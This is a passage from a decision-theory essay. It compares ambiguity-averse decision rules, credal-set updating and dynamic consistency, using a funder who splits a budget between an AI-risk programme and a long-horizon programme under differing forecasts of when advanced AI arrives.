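Equal weights on 0.2 and 0.8 average to q = 0.5. A critic can fairly say that a funder who can supply such weights has a precise belief and should maximise expected value with it. The immediate reply is that the smooth model combines precise weights with a dislike of options whose value depends on which forecast is right, so the average alone does not determine what the funder does. With a above 0.18, the funder hedges, while someone who is sure that q = 0.5 puts everything into the AI programme.

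Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, argues that this combination is unstable. He imagines an urn with three balls, one labelled r and the others labelled b or g in an unknown mix. The label on a ball drawn from this urn determines whether a second urn holds one red ball with one blue and one green, with two blue, or with two green. People who dislike ambiguity will prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue. For the same reason, they should prefer a bet on the label r to a bet on the label b, since they know even less about the labels. But if the colours are the states of the world, the smooth model evaluates bets on the labels with ordinary probabilities, so it cannot produce this preference. The funder's version would be a bet on which forecaster is right, which the model treats as no more ambiguous than a coin toss.

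Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein left the first urn out of the description of the states. If each state specifies both the label and the colour, the unknown probabilities include those of the labels, and the model assigns weights to the possible contents of the first urn. It then implies aversion to ambiguity about both draws, and more so for the labels, as Epstein thinks it should.

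Epstein anticipated this move and objected that it would make the model impossible to refute when the first urn exists only in someone's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that a model can be worth having even if some of its implications cannot be tested in some settings, and that a description of the problem should always include whatever the person has information about.

Their reply seems adequate for urns, but it leaves the funder with an awkward choice about what to treat as the unknown probabilities. Suppose the funder thinks Kokotajlo deserves a weight of either 30% or 70%, with the rest going to the panel. Following Klibanoff and colleagues, the funder could treat those two weightings as the unknown probabilities. They correspond to q = 0.38 and q = 0.62, both above 0.375, so the AI programme gets the whole budget however large a is. If the funder instead treats the forecasts themselves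 as the unknown probabilities, the average is still q = 0.5 but the budget is divided. An urn's contents settle what the possible probabilities are, but nothing comparable does so for arrival dates, and the model gives no rule for the level at which the funder should start being cautious.

The dispute also bears on whether anyone can measure a. Economists who apply the smooth model to financial markets have taken their values of a from Ellsberg-style choices, which makes sense only if the curve describes the person and the weights describe the situation. Epstein denies this separation. In his example, someone learns that the first urn, now with 90 balls, has at least 20 of each uncertain label. Bets on blue should become more attractive, but by symmetry the weights on the three labels stay equal, so only a change in the curve could explain the added appeal. Klibanoff and colleagues again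 put the weights on the urn's possible contents. The news then rules out the most lopsided contents, and the curve need not change.

Even if they are right, the funder has another difficulty, because the value of a depends on the unit in which good is measured. A value found with $100 prizes can't be applied to a grant until somebody decides how many dollars in the experiment correspond to one unit in the table. The exponential curve causes this dependence. Epstein mentions that applied work uses a power of the expected value instead, and with a power curve the shares do not depend on the unit.

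With the exponential curve, the AI programme's share also depends on the size of the budget. If the budget and everything it achieves were ten times larger, the share would be 0.5 + 0.0092/a. A funder with a = 0.1 would put all of the original budget into the AI programme but only 59% of the larger one.

### Confidence and stakes

The decision theorist Brian Hill thinks a probability judgement should guide a decision only if the person's confidence in it is high enough for what is at stake. He represents confidence by a series of sets of probability distributions, each containing the one before. The smallest set contains the distributions that fit all the person's judgements, including the shaky ones. Distributions in the larger sets have to fit only the judgements the person holds more firmly. The stakes determine which set to use, and the person then applies a rule such as maxmin to it.

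Suppose the funder finds Ord's forecast the most plausible. The set might contain only his q of 0.5 for a small grant, run from 0.4 to 0.6 for a medium grant, and run from 0.2 to 0.8 for the whole endowment. The first two sets lie above 0.375, so the funder gives small and medium grants to the AI programme. The third contains 0.375, so the funder divides the endowment evenly. A funder who starts from the panel's 0.2 would give small grants to the long-horizon programme. But both funders split the money evenly once their sets are wide enough to contain 0.375, so their disagreement about the best forecast affects only the smaller decisions.

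On Hill's account, the stakes determine how much confidence a decision requires but don't change the beliefs themselves, since the series of sets stays the same. Similarly, someone may choose a restaurant on a hunch but want much better grounds for choosing a surgeon.

The approach also answers the complaint that a forecast just inside the set counts as much as the most credible one, because outlying forecasts enter only when the stakes are high. The funder only has to judge the panel's forecast less plausible than Ord's, without assigning it a specific weight such as 30% or 50%.

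The stakes are harder to define. A foundation with an endowment of $100 million could make one decision about all of it or a hundred decisions about $1 million each. If $1 million counts as a small grant, all hundred grants go to the AI programme, and the foundation has committed its whole endowment in a way it would have rejected as a single decision. To prevent this, it has to judge the stakes by the total it will eventually spend. Similar reasoning could add the spending of other funders who rely on the same forecasts, and then hardly any grant would count as small.

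### What the funder has to supply

The rules differ most in the information they require. The table assumes linear returns and a set from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Rule | Judgement about the forecasts | Judgement about caution | AI programme's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | A single q | None | 100% at q = 0.5 |
| Maxmin | Lowest and highest q | None | 50% |
| Alpha-maxmin | Lowest and highest q | α | 100% if α is below 0.71, otherwise 50% |
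| Smooth model | A weight for each forecast | a, in units of good | From 100% down towards 50%, with equal weights |
| Confidence approach with maxmin | A series of widening ranges | The range that each level of stakes requires | 100% for small grants and 50% for large ones, starting from Ord |

In a problem with two outcomes, alpha-maxmin with a moderately pessimistic α is equivalent to maxmin with a narrower range of probabilities. So although alpha-maxmin looks like the simplest improvement on maxmin, since it adds just one number, a funder might do better to argue directly about which forecasts belong in the range, because that argument would be about AI.

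The smooth model requires more inputs, including the weights that many people use a set of probabilities to avoid specifying, but its results are less sensitive to rough estimates. If a is 0.5 and the funder can say only that Kokotajlo deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, with the rest going to the panel, the AI programme's share of the budget is between 60% and 77%. Under alpha-maxmin, a funder who can say only that α is between 0.7 and 0.72 still does not know whether to give the programme half the budget or all of it.

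## Rules that leave several allocations permitted

Maxmin, alpha-maxmin and the smooth model each reach an answer by adding something to the forecasts, such as pessimism or weights. A funder who adopted a set of forecasts to suspend judgement may prefer a rule that excludes allocations based on the forecasts alone.

Interval dominance excludes an option if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. Maximality excludes an option if some single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility, which Levi championed, permits an option only if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one distribution.

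Of these three rules, interval dominance is the least strict and E-admissibility the strictest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) proves that every E-admissible option also passes maximality, and that every option that passes maximality also passes interval dominance. In the paper's example, someone chooses among six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Interval dominance keeps five of the bets, maximality four and E-admissibility three.

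Interval dominance is too weak to be much use alone. Suppose a badly run version of the AI programme does 1 unit less good than the original, whatever the arrival date. Its expected value runs from 2.6 to 7.4, which overlaps with the original's 3.6 to 8.4, so interval dominance permits it. Maximality excludes it because it is 1 unit worse than the original under every forecast.

### Which splits survive

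When q runs from 0.2 to 0.8, no split has a lower expectation above 5, and every split has an upper expectation of at least 5, so interval dominance excludes none of them. Maximality also excludes none, because any change to a split lowers its expectation under some forecast. Under either rule, the funder may give the AI programme anything from 0 to 100%.

The allocations that E-admissibility permits depend on how the funder built the set of probabilities. If the set is the whole range, it includes q = 0.375, where every split ties for best, so the rule permits every split. If the set contains only the three named forecasts, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the rule permits only giving the AI programme nothing, which is best on the expert panel's forecast, or giving it everything, which is best on Ord's and Kokotajlo's. Maxmin still recommends the even split, which is not best on any of the three forecasts.

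The table gives the permitted shares for the AI programme when returns are linear and when they grow with the square root of the share.

| Rule | Linear, whole range | Linear, named forecasts only | Square root, whole range | Square root, named forecasts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 24% to 96% | 24% to 96% |
| E-admissibility | 0 to 100% | 0% or 100% | 24% to 96% | 24%, 69% or 96% |
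| Maxmin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With linear returns, E-admissibility permits a divided budget only because the set contains the exact value 0.375. Diminishing returns remove this dependence on a single value, since each value of q then has its own best share. Under the permissive rules, a wider range of q then also permits a wider range of shares. If q runs from 0.37 to 0.38, the permitted shares are between 49% and 51%, and if it runs from 0 to 1, they are between 6% and 100%. Troffaes sees an advantage in these rules because more definite beliefs never enlarge the list of permitted options. Maxmin usually permits only one option, even in complete ignorance.

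Maximality and E-admissibility agree in the whole-range columns because of a theorem of Walley's, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues cite in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The two rules coincide when the set of distributions is closed and convex and the options include all their own mixtures. Three isolated forecasts are not a convex set, so the theorem does not apply to them. Levi would add the mixtures of the forecasts, but *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) defines E-admissibility for any non-empty set, so a funder who distrusts those mixtures can leave them out.

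The rules can also disagree when the options don't include mixtures. Schervish and colleagues describe a choice between a bet that pays 1 in one state of the world, a bet that pays 1 in the other, and a guaranteed 0.4, where each state has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Maxmin selects the guaranteed 0.4. E-admissibility excludes it, since one of the bets is always worth at least 0.5, and maximality permits all three. Permitting the 0.4 looks like a mistake, because tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets is worth 0.5 whatever the probabilities are. Troffaes makes the same objection with his own bets.

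Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, nevertheless prefers maximality, partly because under E-admissibility the comparison between two options can depend on what else is available. For the funder with three named forecasts, the even split is permissible when the only alternative is the AI programme, because the split is better at q = 0.2. It is also permissible when the only alternative is the long-horizon programme, because it is better at 0.5 and 0.8. It becomes impermissible when both programmes are available.

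His other reason is that E-admissibility conflicts with the common preferences in Ellsberg's 90-marble case, since no distribution makes both preferred bets strictly better than their rivals. This seems less persuasive, because the rule also permits an option that only ties for best. If blue and yellow each have a probability of 1/3, both of Ellsberg's comparisons are ties, so the rule permits the common choices, even if it cannot explain why people feel strongly about them.

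### Small improvements

Suppose the AI programme does s more units of good whatever the date. It is then better than the long-horizon programme if 16q − 6 + s is positive, which at q = 0.2 requires s to be more than 2.8. Any smaller improvement leaves the long-horizon programme permissible, even one of 2.5, which raises the AI programme's expected value under the panel's forecast from 3.6 to 6.1. If instead the long-horizon programme improved, it would have to do more than 6.8 extra units of good before the funder had to choose it.

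Decision theorists call this insensitivity to small improvements, or to "mild sweetening". The improvement still matters, because maximality excludes the old version of the AI programme when both versions are available. But maximality permits the long-horizon programme alongside the new version.

New evidence can likewise be too weak to settle a choice. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni imagines someone who has no idea whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and who gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 signatures on an open letter calling for one. If the number rises to 40,000, the case for a pause is a little stronger, but the person may reasonably still have no idea whether it would reduce the risk. Evidence for early arrival would have to raise the lowest forecast from 0.2 to above 0.375 to settle the funder's choice.

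This is a reasonable way to treat a bonus of 0.1, but it is harder to accept for a bonus of 2.5. A funder who feels that a bonus of 2.5 should obviously decide the matter probably doesn't believe q could be as low as 0.2.

### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen argues that maximality leaves open the choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation and donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which most people who think about effective giving consider easy. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, achieved something as good as preventing a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 each.

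Mogensen argues that someone who cares impartially about consequences has to count all of them, including those centuries away, and that these distant effects account for nearly all the difference in expected value between two donations. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies disagree about which. A larger population may bring more inventions, or more strain on the environment. Either could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and even a minute change in that risk could outweigh the lives saved now. Mogensen thinks the evidence on all this is too thin and conflicting to justify a single probability distribution. A reasonable set of distributions will probably include one under which Make-A-Wish does more good, in which case maximality permits giving to either charity.

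*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives illustrative numbers for a donor choosing between bed nets and Make-A-Wish. A saved child is worth 10, a wish is worth 1, and the future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor chooses Make-A-Wish, and some p between 0.3 and 0.8 if the donor chooses bed nets. Make-A-Wish then has an expected value of 6, and the bed nets have an expected value of 60 − 150p, which ranges from 15 to −60. The bed nets are better only if p is below 0.36, so a rise of six percentage points in the risk of resources running out cancels the undisputed advantage of 9 from saving a child rather than granting a wish.

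Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the set of distributions must be this wide, and relies on the reader's intuition that it should be. He notes that E-admissibility might avoid the conclusion that giving to Make-A-Wish is permissible. If bed nets are harmful because they increase the population, a family planning charity should do more good than Make-A-Wish. If some specialised charity of this kind beats Make-A-Wish under every distribution where bed nets do not, Make-A-Wish is never the best option and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality still permits it, unless a single one of those charities does better under every distribution. Mogensen doubts that anyone can identify charities whose own side effects are well enough understood.

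### Whether this refutes imprecise beliefs

Some philosophers find the conclusion absurd enough to discredit the beliefs behind it. DiGiovanni cites Richard Chappell and a later paper by Mogensen himself and David Thorstad as examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson similarly argues that sets of probabilities lead to paralysis and that this reveals a flaw in the theory of belief. The encyclopedia's reply is that one reason for using sets was to be able to represent options as incomparable.

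DiGiovanni also replies that maximality gives ordinary advice about ordinary aims. Under every plausible distribution, wandering blindly in the road is more dangerous than using the pavement, so maximality requires someone who wants to avoid injury to use the pavement. The strange results appear only when the aim is to improve the whole future impartially, and he thinks the fault may lie in that aim. He also considers it motivated reasoning to adopt precise beliefs about the far future because imprecise ones have unwelcome moral consequences.

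The second reply is right about evidence, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. Most people believe that bed nets are a better use of money than granting wishes, and they are more confident of this than of any theory about how to represent ignorance. They can treat that confidence as a reason to suspect that the set is too wide, or that the rule gives the set's least credible members too much influence. Mogensen is in roughly this position. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but says he doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty. He also concedes that maximality has other faults, such as letting someone refuse, one at a time, two bets that together guarantee a profit.

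### Choosing among what is left

DiGiovanni proposes that a donor first rule out the options that total consequences exclude, then choose among the rest on other moral grounds. He mentions a duty to address ongoing atrocities, which he thinks supports work against factory farming, and moral constraints on how one may act regardless of the results. He also suggests spending more effort on working out what a good decision under such uncertainty would be.

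A foundation could apply this proposal to the two programmes. It might think it owes most to people alive now, which could favour the AI programme if a badly handled early arrival would mainly hurt them. Or it might have promised ten years of support to researchers in the long-horizon programme. These are real reasons, but neither depends on q, so a foundation that followed them would make the same grant if the panel's forecast rose from 0.2 to 0.3, or if Kokotajlo's fell to 0.6. The proposal therefore offers no advice about timelines except that the forecasts have not settled the question. It may also fail to favour either programme. DiGiovanni points out that a duty to address atrocities hardly supports work that might just as well make future ones worse, and both programmes depend on effects that are years away.

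Kollin and colleagues propose a more systematic rule called bracketing. In one version, the donor sets aside the beneficiaries for whom it is unclear which option is better and decides by what is best for the others. In the malaria case, this removes future generations and leaves a choice between saving a child's life and granting a child's wish, so the donor chooses the bed nets. Bracketing doesn't help the funder if the AI programme and the long-horizon programme benefit different people. Each group is then better off with its own programme under every forecast, so nobody is set aside, and adding the two groups together brings back the original disagreement.

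Levi's theory uses a second criterion that does depend on the forecasts. Schervish and colleagues explain that he applies E-admissibility first and then other considerations, such as security. Suppose security means the lowest expected value, and a funder uses only the three named forecasts. The two surviving allocations have lowest expected values of 3.6 and 1.6, so the funder gives everything to the AI programme. With square-root returns, the same procedure picks Ord's 69%. The procedure is still pessimistic, but it never picks an allocation that every forecaster in the set rejects. But with the whole range and linear returns, it gives the maxmin split again.

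### When the rules do decide

Permissive rules can give a definite answer when the whole range lies on one side of the break-even probability. Without the panel's forecast, q runs from 0.5 to 0.8, and both maximality and E-admissibility require the funder to give the AI programme the whole budget. Interval dominance still permits any AI share above about 65%. If q ran from 0.2 to 0.3, maximality and E-admissibility would require the funder to give the whole budget to the long-horizon programme. With square-root returns, a range from 0.5 to 0.8 permits only AI shares between 69% and 96%.

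When the range contains 0.375, these rules also exclude any project with a guaranteed value below 5, because the even split does better under every forecast. They exclude any AI grant that does less good than another AI grant of the same size both when arrival is early and when it is late. Much of a foundation's work consists of comparisons like these, which it can settle without agreement about dates.

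All of this assumes that the payoffs are known, which Mogensen's argument calls into question. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set contains a distribution under which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call that confidence unjustified because attempts to steer the far future can backfire. For example, cuts to nuclear arsenals can weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. In the running example, with q between 0.5 and 0.8, the AI programme is better under every forecast only if it does more than 6 units of good after an early arrival, and the table lists 10. A funder who thinks the true figure could be 5 has an open choice again, even though all the remaining forecasts are above 0.375.

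## Revising the allocation when evidence arrives

So far the funder has made one decision, using the forecasts available in 2026. But it can also wait and spend the money in 2028, when it will know more about how fast AI is progressing. A funder with a single probability revises it by Bayes' rule and still likes the plan it made beforehand, so waiting raises no special problem. A maxmin funder with a set of forecasts, however, can ignore evidence that is worth following under every forecast in the set.

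### Updating each forecast separately

The usual way to revise a credal set is prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule to each member separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the standard assumption. A member drops out only if it assigned the evidence zero probability. Wang (2003), in *Conditional preferences and updating*, derives the method from axioms, under the name "generalized Bayes rule", and treats it as the natural updating rule to use with maxmin.

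Suppose that in 2028, before spending the budget, the funder gets a reading of AI progress that is either "fast" or "slow". It will be "fast" with probability 0.8 if arrival is going to be early and 0.4 if it is going to be late. Every member of the set accepts these two figures, so nobody disputes how reliable the reading is. A forecaster whose probability of early arrival was q then moves to

0.8q / [0.8q + 0.4(1 − q)] = 2q/(1 + q)

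after "fast", and to q/(3 − 2q) after "slow".

| Forecast | Before | After "fast" | After "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Ord | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Kokotajlo | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

The range for q becomes 0.33 to 0.89 after "fast" and 0.08 to 0.57 after "slow". Both ranges are a little narrower than the original. (That is not guaranteed. In what is called dilation, a range widens whatever the news.)

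Prior-by-prior updating revises each forecaster's beliefs but doesn't give more weight to the forecaster who better predicted the evidence. Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 72% chance of a "fast" reading, and the panel's implied 48%. After a fast reading, a funder who had weighted the two equally would put 60% on Kokotajlo's forecast and 40% on the panel's. A credal set has no weights to update, so the panel's forecast remains a full member.

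### A good plan that nobody carries out

Both new ranges contain the break-even probability of 0.375, so the maxmin funder splits the budget evenly after either reading. The grant does 5 units of good in both cases.

The funder could instead follow the signal, giving everything to the AI programme after "fast" and everything to the long-horizon programme after "slow". If arrival is early, this policy does 10 units of good with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 8. If arrival is late, it does 2 with probability 0.4 and 8 with probability 0.6, for an average of 5.6. The expected value is therefore 5.6 + 2.4q, which is above 5 for every q.

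The funder would arrive at something close to this by applying maxmin to whole plans in 2026. Let f be the AI programme's share after "fast" and s its share after "slow". The plan does 8f + 2s units of good on average if arrival is early, and 8 − 2.4f − 3.6s if it is late. Raising f from 0 to 1 adds 8 units in the early case and loses 2.4 in the late one, while the same increase in s adds only 2 and loses 3.6. The best plan therefore sets s to zero and raises f until the two outcomes are equal, at 8f = 8 − 2.4f, or f of about 0.77.

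| Plan | At q = 0.2 | At q = 0.8 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split after either reading | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the signal | 6.08 | 7.52 | 6.08 |
| 77% to AI after "fast", nothing after "slow" | 6.15 | 6.15 | 6.15 |

In 2028, the funder no longer wants to carry out the plan that was best beforehand. After "fast", the lower expectation of giving the AI programme 77% is 4.82, because the panel's forecast is now 0.33, so the funder prefers the even split, whose lower expectation is 5. After "slow", the lower expectation of giving the programme nothing is 3.43, because Kokotajlo's forecast is still 0.57, and the funder again prefers the even split. This violates dynamic consistency, which requires that a plan judged best beforehand still be judged best when the time comes to carry it out.

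The failure occurs because the funder worries about a different forecast after each reading. After "fast" the funder worries that the panel was right, and after "slow" that Kokotajlo was right. No single forecast in the set justifies both worries. A funder judging the whole plan in advance has to apply the same forecast to both readings. If the panel is right, for instance, the plan does poorly after "fast" but very well after "slow", and the average is 6.15. Once the funder knows the reading, the result under the other reading no longer counts.

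The loss from abandoning the plan depends on how returns diminish. With square-root returns, the best plan gives the AI programme about 67% after "fast" and 17% after "slow", and is worth about 7.36. The even split is worth 7.07, so switching to it loses about 4% of the plan's value, compared with 19% when returns are linear.

### The case against ambiguity aversion

Economists have known of this conflict for decades. Al-Najjar and Weinstein used it to argue that ambiguity aversion is irrational in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft published the next year as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after seeing it analyzed. The common choices in Ellsberg's experiments may pass this test when there is only one decision to make, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue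 that those choices fail it when information arrives between decisions.

Their examples use an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest red or yellow in an unknown mix. In one example, a person pays a small fee for a bet that wins 10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the person is told so and chooses between betting on black and betting on red. Beforehand, the person plans to choose red, because "red or yellow" has a known chance of 2/3. But once yellow is ruled out, the chance of black is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3, so a maxmin chooser switches to black. The person has then paid a fee to bet on "black or yellow", and whichever ball is drawn, they are worse off than if they had taken the same bet without the fee, which was also available.

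The funder's loss is less stark, because following the signal does not always beat the even split. It achieves nothing if the reading is "slow" and arrival is then early. But it has a higher expected value under every forecast in the set, which was meant to contain every forecast worth taking seriously. It is hard to see how the funder could defend the even split to the people the money was meant to help.

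Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider four responses to this problem. One is to make plans without noticing that one will abandon them, as the person with the urn does, but hardly anyone defends this. The others are to stick to the plan, to change the set of probabilities, or to foresee the change of mind and plan around it.

### Sticking to the plan

The funder could commit to the advance plan in 2026 and carry it out in 2028. This would secure the 6.15, but the 2028 decision would then depend on things that can no longer happen.

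Suppose an earlier contract fixes how the money is split after a "slow" reading, and the funder chooses only the AI programme's share after a "fast" one. The best share is 77% if the contract gives everything to the long-horizon programme, 50% if it splits the money evenly, and 23% if it gives everything to the AI programme. Once the reading comes in "fast", the contract has no further effect and the funder's beliefs about arrival are the same in all three cases, yet the plan gives a different grant in each.

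This breaks a principle that decision theorists call consequentialism, which here, unlike in ethics, means that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Al-Najjar and Weinstein give an example with a sunk cost. Someone can pay to raise the prize on yellow from 0 to 10, and then, if the ball isn't yellow, bet on black or red. A maxmin planner pays if the price is 3 and later bets on red, but doesn't pay if the price is 4 and later bets on black. Two such planners, one offered each price, would have the same information and face the same prizes when they bet, but they would choose differently because one of them had already spent money.

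In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a published reply, Siniscalchi thinks that this example relies on economists' aversion to sunk costs. The price determines only which plan is best at the start. If it were zero, a person who has the prize on yellow and one who doesn't would still differ in their later bets in the same way. That is correct, but a forgone prize still influences a bet to which it is no longer relevant.

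Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff build adherence to the original plan into the updating itself, which makes it look less obstinate. Their rules update only some members of the set, chosen so that the original plan remains optimal. In the funder's case, such a rule would discard every q below 0.23 after "fast". The revised range would then start at exactly 0.375, and 77% would again be among the best shares. After "slow", the rule would have to discard at least every q above 0.64. It would therefore drop the panel's forecast after "fast" and Kokotajlo's after "slow". This resembles learning, since in each case the discarded forecast had given the observed reading a lower probability. But the rule discards the forecast only because keeping it would stop the original plan from being optimal, and with a different contract for the "slow" case it would discard different forecasts.

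Al-Najjar and Weinstein would ask someone who updates this way, "Why let a state irrelevant to your present situation affect your decision?" Siniscalchi answers that the rules are meant to depend on the original situation, so the complaint amounts to a dislike of them. He shares the dislike and offers what he considers a better example. An urn of 90 balls has 30 black ones, at most 30 red ones, and the rest yellow. Someone learns that the ball isn't yellow and can bet on black or red. If yellow would have paid nothing, one of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules keeps every distribution. If yellow would have paid 1 and the person had planned to bet on red, the rule keeps only the distribution in which the three colours are equally likely. The person has learned the same thing about the same urn in both cases, yet sees ambiguity only in the first. Siniscalchi thinks this is a lot to accept for the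 sake of consistency, because most writers, Ellsberg included, take ambiguity to depend on the quality of one's information.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for AI alignment research, also uses maxmin and preserves the plan, but it doesn't discard any forecasts. It replaces credal sets with more general objects called infradistributions, as the forum post *Imprecise Probability I* mentions. Roughly, an update keeps two numbers for each member alongside its revised probabilities: the evidence's prior probability under that member, and the expected value from the cases that the evidence has ruled out.

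For the funder after a "fast" reading, the panel's forecast carries 0.48, the chance it gave to "fast", and 3.84, the good it expected the plan to do through "slow" readings. Kokotajlo's carries 0.72 and 0.96. To judge a share x for the AI programme, the funder multiplies its expected value under each revised forecast by the first number and adds the second:

Panel: 0.48(5.33 − 0.67x) + 3.84 = 6.4 − 0.32x

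Kokotajlo: 0.72(0.89 + 8.22x) + 0.96 = 1.6 + 5.92x

The lower of these is highest where they are equal, at x = 0.77, as the plan requires. The plan gives so much to the AI programme because the calculation also counts the cases where progress turned out slow. If the panel is right, the funder was already doing well in those cases, so a poor result after "fast" matters less. The drawback is the same as with Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, because the second number depends on what would have happened after a reading that never came.

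### Changing the set

Epstein and Schneider (2003) keep both prior-by-prior updating and consequentialism, and restrict which sets of priors a person may hold. They prove that maxmin preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is "rectangular" and the person updates it prior by prior. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of the probabilities of the readings from one member, the revised beliefs after "fast" from a second, and the revised beliefs after "slow" from a third.

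The funder's set is not rectangular, because every distribution in it must give a "fast" reading a probability of 0.8 if arrival will be early and 0.4 if it will be late. To make the set rectangular, the funder must add the missing combinations. One of them combines the panel's 48% chance of a "fast" reading and its 0.33 probability of early arrival after "fast" with Kokotajlo's 0.57 after "slow". Under this distribution, fast progress makes early arrival less likely. The probability of a "fast" reading becomes 0.35 if arrival will be early and 0.59 if it will be late, which contradicts the funder's original figures.

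Following the signal is worth only about 4.0 under this new member, so the even split is now both the best plan before the signal and the best choice after it. The funder has become consistent by giving up the plan worth 6.15. The range for q is still 0.2 to 0.8, so a funder who looked only at the range would not notice the change.

Someone could believe that fast progress makes early arrival less likely, perhaps because it might frighten governments into a slowdown. A funder who takes that possibility seriously should include it, and should then trust the signal less. But the theorem is not evidence that fast progress has this effect. Al-Najjar and Weinstein make a related objection with an urn example, in which the set is rectangular if the person will learn whether the ball is black, but not if they will learn whether it is yellow. They see nothing peculiar about learning whether the ball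 is yellow, and think a theory of rational choice should be able to advise someone who does.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, defends rectangular sets in a different way. He points out that a plan covers the situations a person expects to face, which may differ from those on a theorist's diagram. In his example, an investor is considering a drug company that is running trials of its only product. The usual argument against ambiguity aversion assumes that she will learn only whether the results are bad. If she thinks the company might also publish the full results, or say nothing, she has more situations to plan for. Her preferences may differ between those situations, and then no single later preference contradicts her present one.

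In the other direction, Hill proves that anyone who is consistent by his standard and sure of learning exactly one item from a fixed list must have a set that is rectangular with respect to that list. So a set that isn't rectangular may show only that the person expects other kinds of news. Most foundations are in this position, since they don't know in 2026 what they will be reading about in 2028. But the funder in the example expects one of two readings, knows how reliable they are, and still has a set that isn't rectangular with respect to them. That funder is inconsistent by Hill's standard too, and has to change either the set or the decision rule.

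### Foreseeing the change of mind

Siniscalchi would abandon the plan. He keeps prior-by-prior updating and allows any set of priors, but assumes that people predict their own later choices and treat them as fixed. A funder who reasons this way in 2026 sees that the 2028 grant will be split evenly whatever the reading. The signal is therefore worth nothing, and spending in 2028 is worth 5, the same as spending now.

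Foresight protects people from the worst mistakes. The person with the urn would foresee the switch to black and never pay the fee. But even with foresight, the funder still loses between 1.08 and 2.52 units of good compared with following the signal, depending on who is right about q.

A funder with foresight would want to bind the later decision in advance, and would give up as much as 1.15 units of good to do so. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find that desire strange. A smoker who throws away his cigarettes is protecting himself against a physical craving, and a player who burns her bridges is trying to influence an opponent. The maxmin chooser faces neither a craving nor an opponent. The threat comes from a model of the world that the chooser made up to think clearly, and a chooser who dislikes what the model implies can change it.

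Siniscalchi replies that decision theory should begin with preferences that have already survived reflection. If a person has thought about the conflict and still holds both preferences, wanting to bind oneself is a sensible response, and calling it absurd only restates a dislike of the inconsistency. He sees no principled line between a craving that people may guard against and a preference that they must reason away. He answers the charge that ambiguity-averse people refuse free information in the same way, arguing that they give up the information for the sake of commitment.

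His defence works for a private person whose choices affect nobody else. It seems weaker for a foundation, because the beneficiaries would lose at least one unit of good, under every forecast the foundation accepts, so that its trustees could act on their feelings about ambiguity in 2028 as well as in 2026.

### Two out of three

Siniscalchi's title refers to a trade-off that both sides accept. A theory can't allow every attitude to ambiguity, be consequentialist and be dynamically consistent all at once. Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism, Epstein and Schneider limit the permitted attitudes, and Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that people should give up ambiguity aversion and use a single probability distribution. They explain Ellsberg's results as a misplaced habit, which Siniscalchi doubts because so many subjects, in several countries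 and age groups, would have had to make the same mistake.

A single q would make the funder consistent, but it would not show the funder what to do with the signal. The signal changes the decision only if q is between about 0.23 and 0.64. With q = 0.2, the funder backs the long-horizon programme even after "fast", and with q = 0.8, the funder backs the AI programme even after "slow". Two of the three named forecasters would therefore ignore the signal, as the maxmin funder does, though each would put all the money in one programme and expect to do more good with it.

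In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) ask how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites, both made-up words. Any answer, such as 72.3%, can be part of a coherent set of beliefs, but it would be odd to call someone rational for giving it. They think rationality involves justification as well as coherence, and that the two can conflict. A health official deciding on a vaccine with unknown risks may have no fully rational choice, because following standard practice, planning for the worst case and inventing a probability are all flawed.

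Gilboa and colleagues are right that it is easy to be consistent if any number will do, but the funder is in a better position than someone asked about cydophines. Following the signal beats the even split for every q from 0 to 1, so the case for it depends only on the payoffs and how reliable the reading is, not on an invented q. The funder can therefore give up the even split in 2028 without being any more precise about arrival dates than before.

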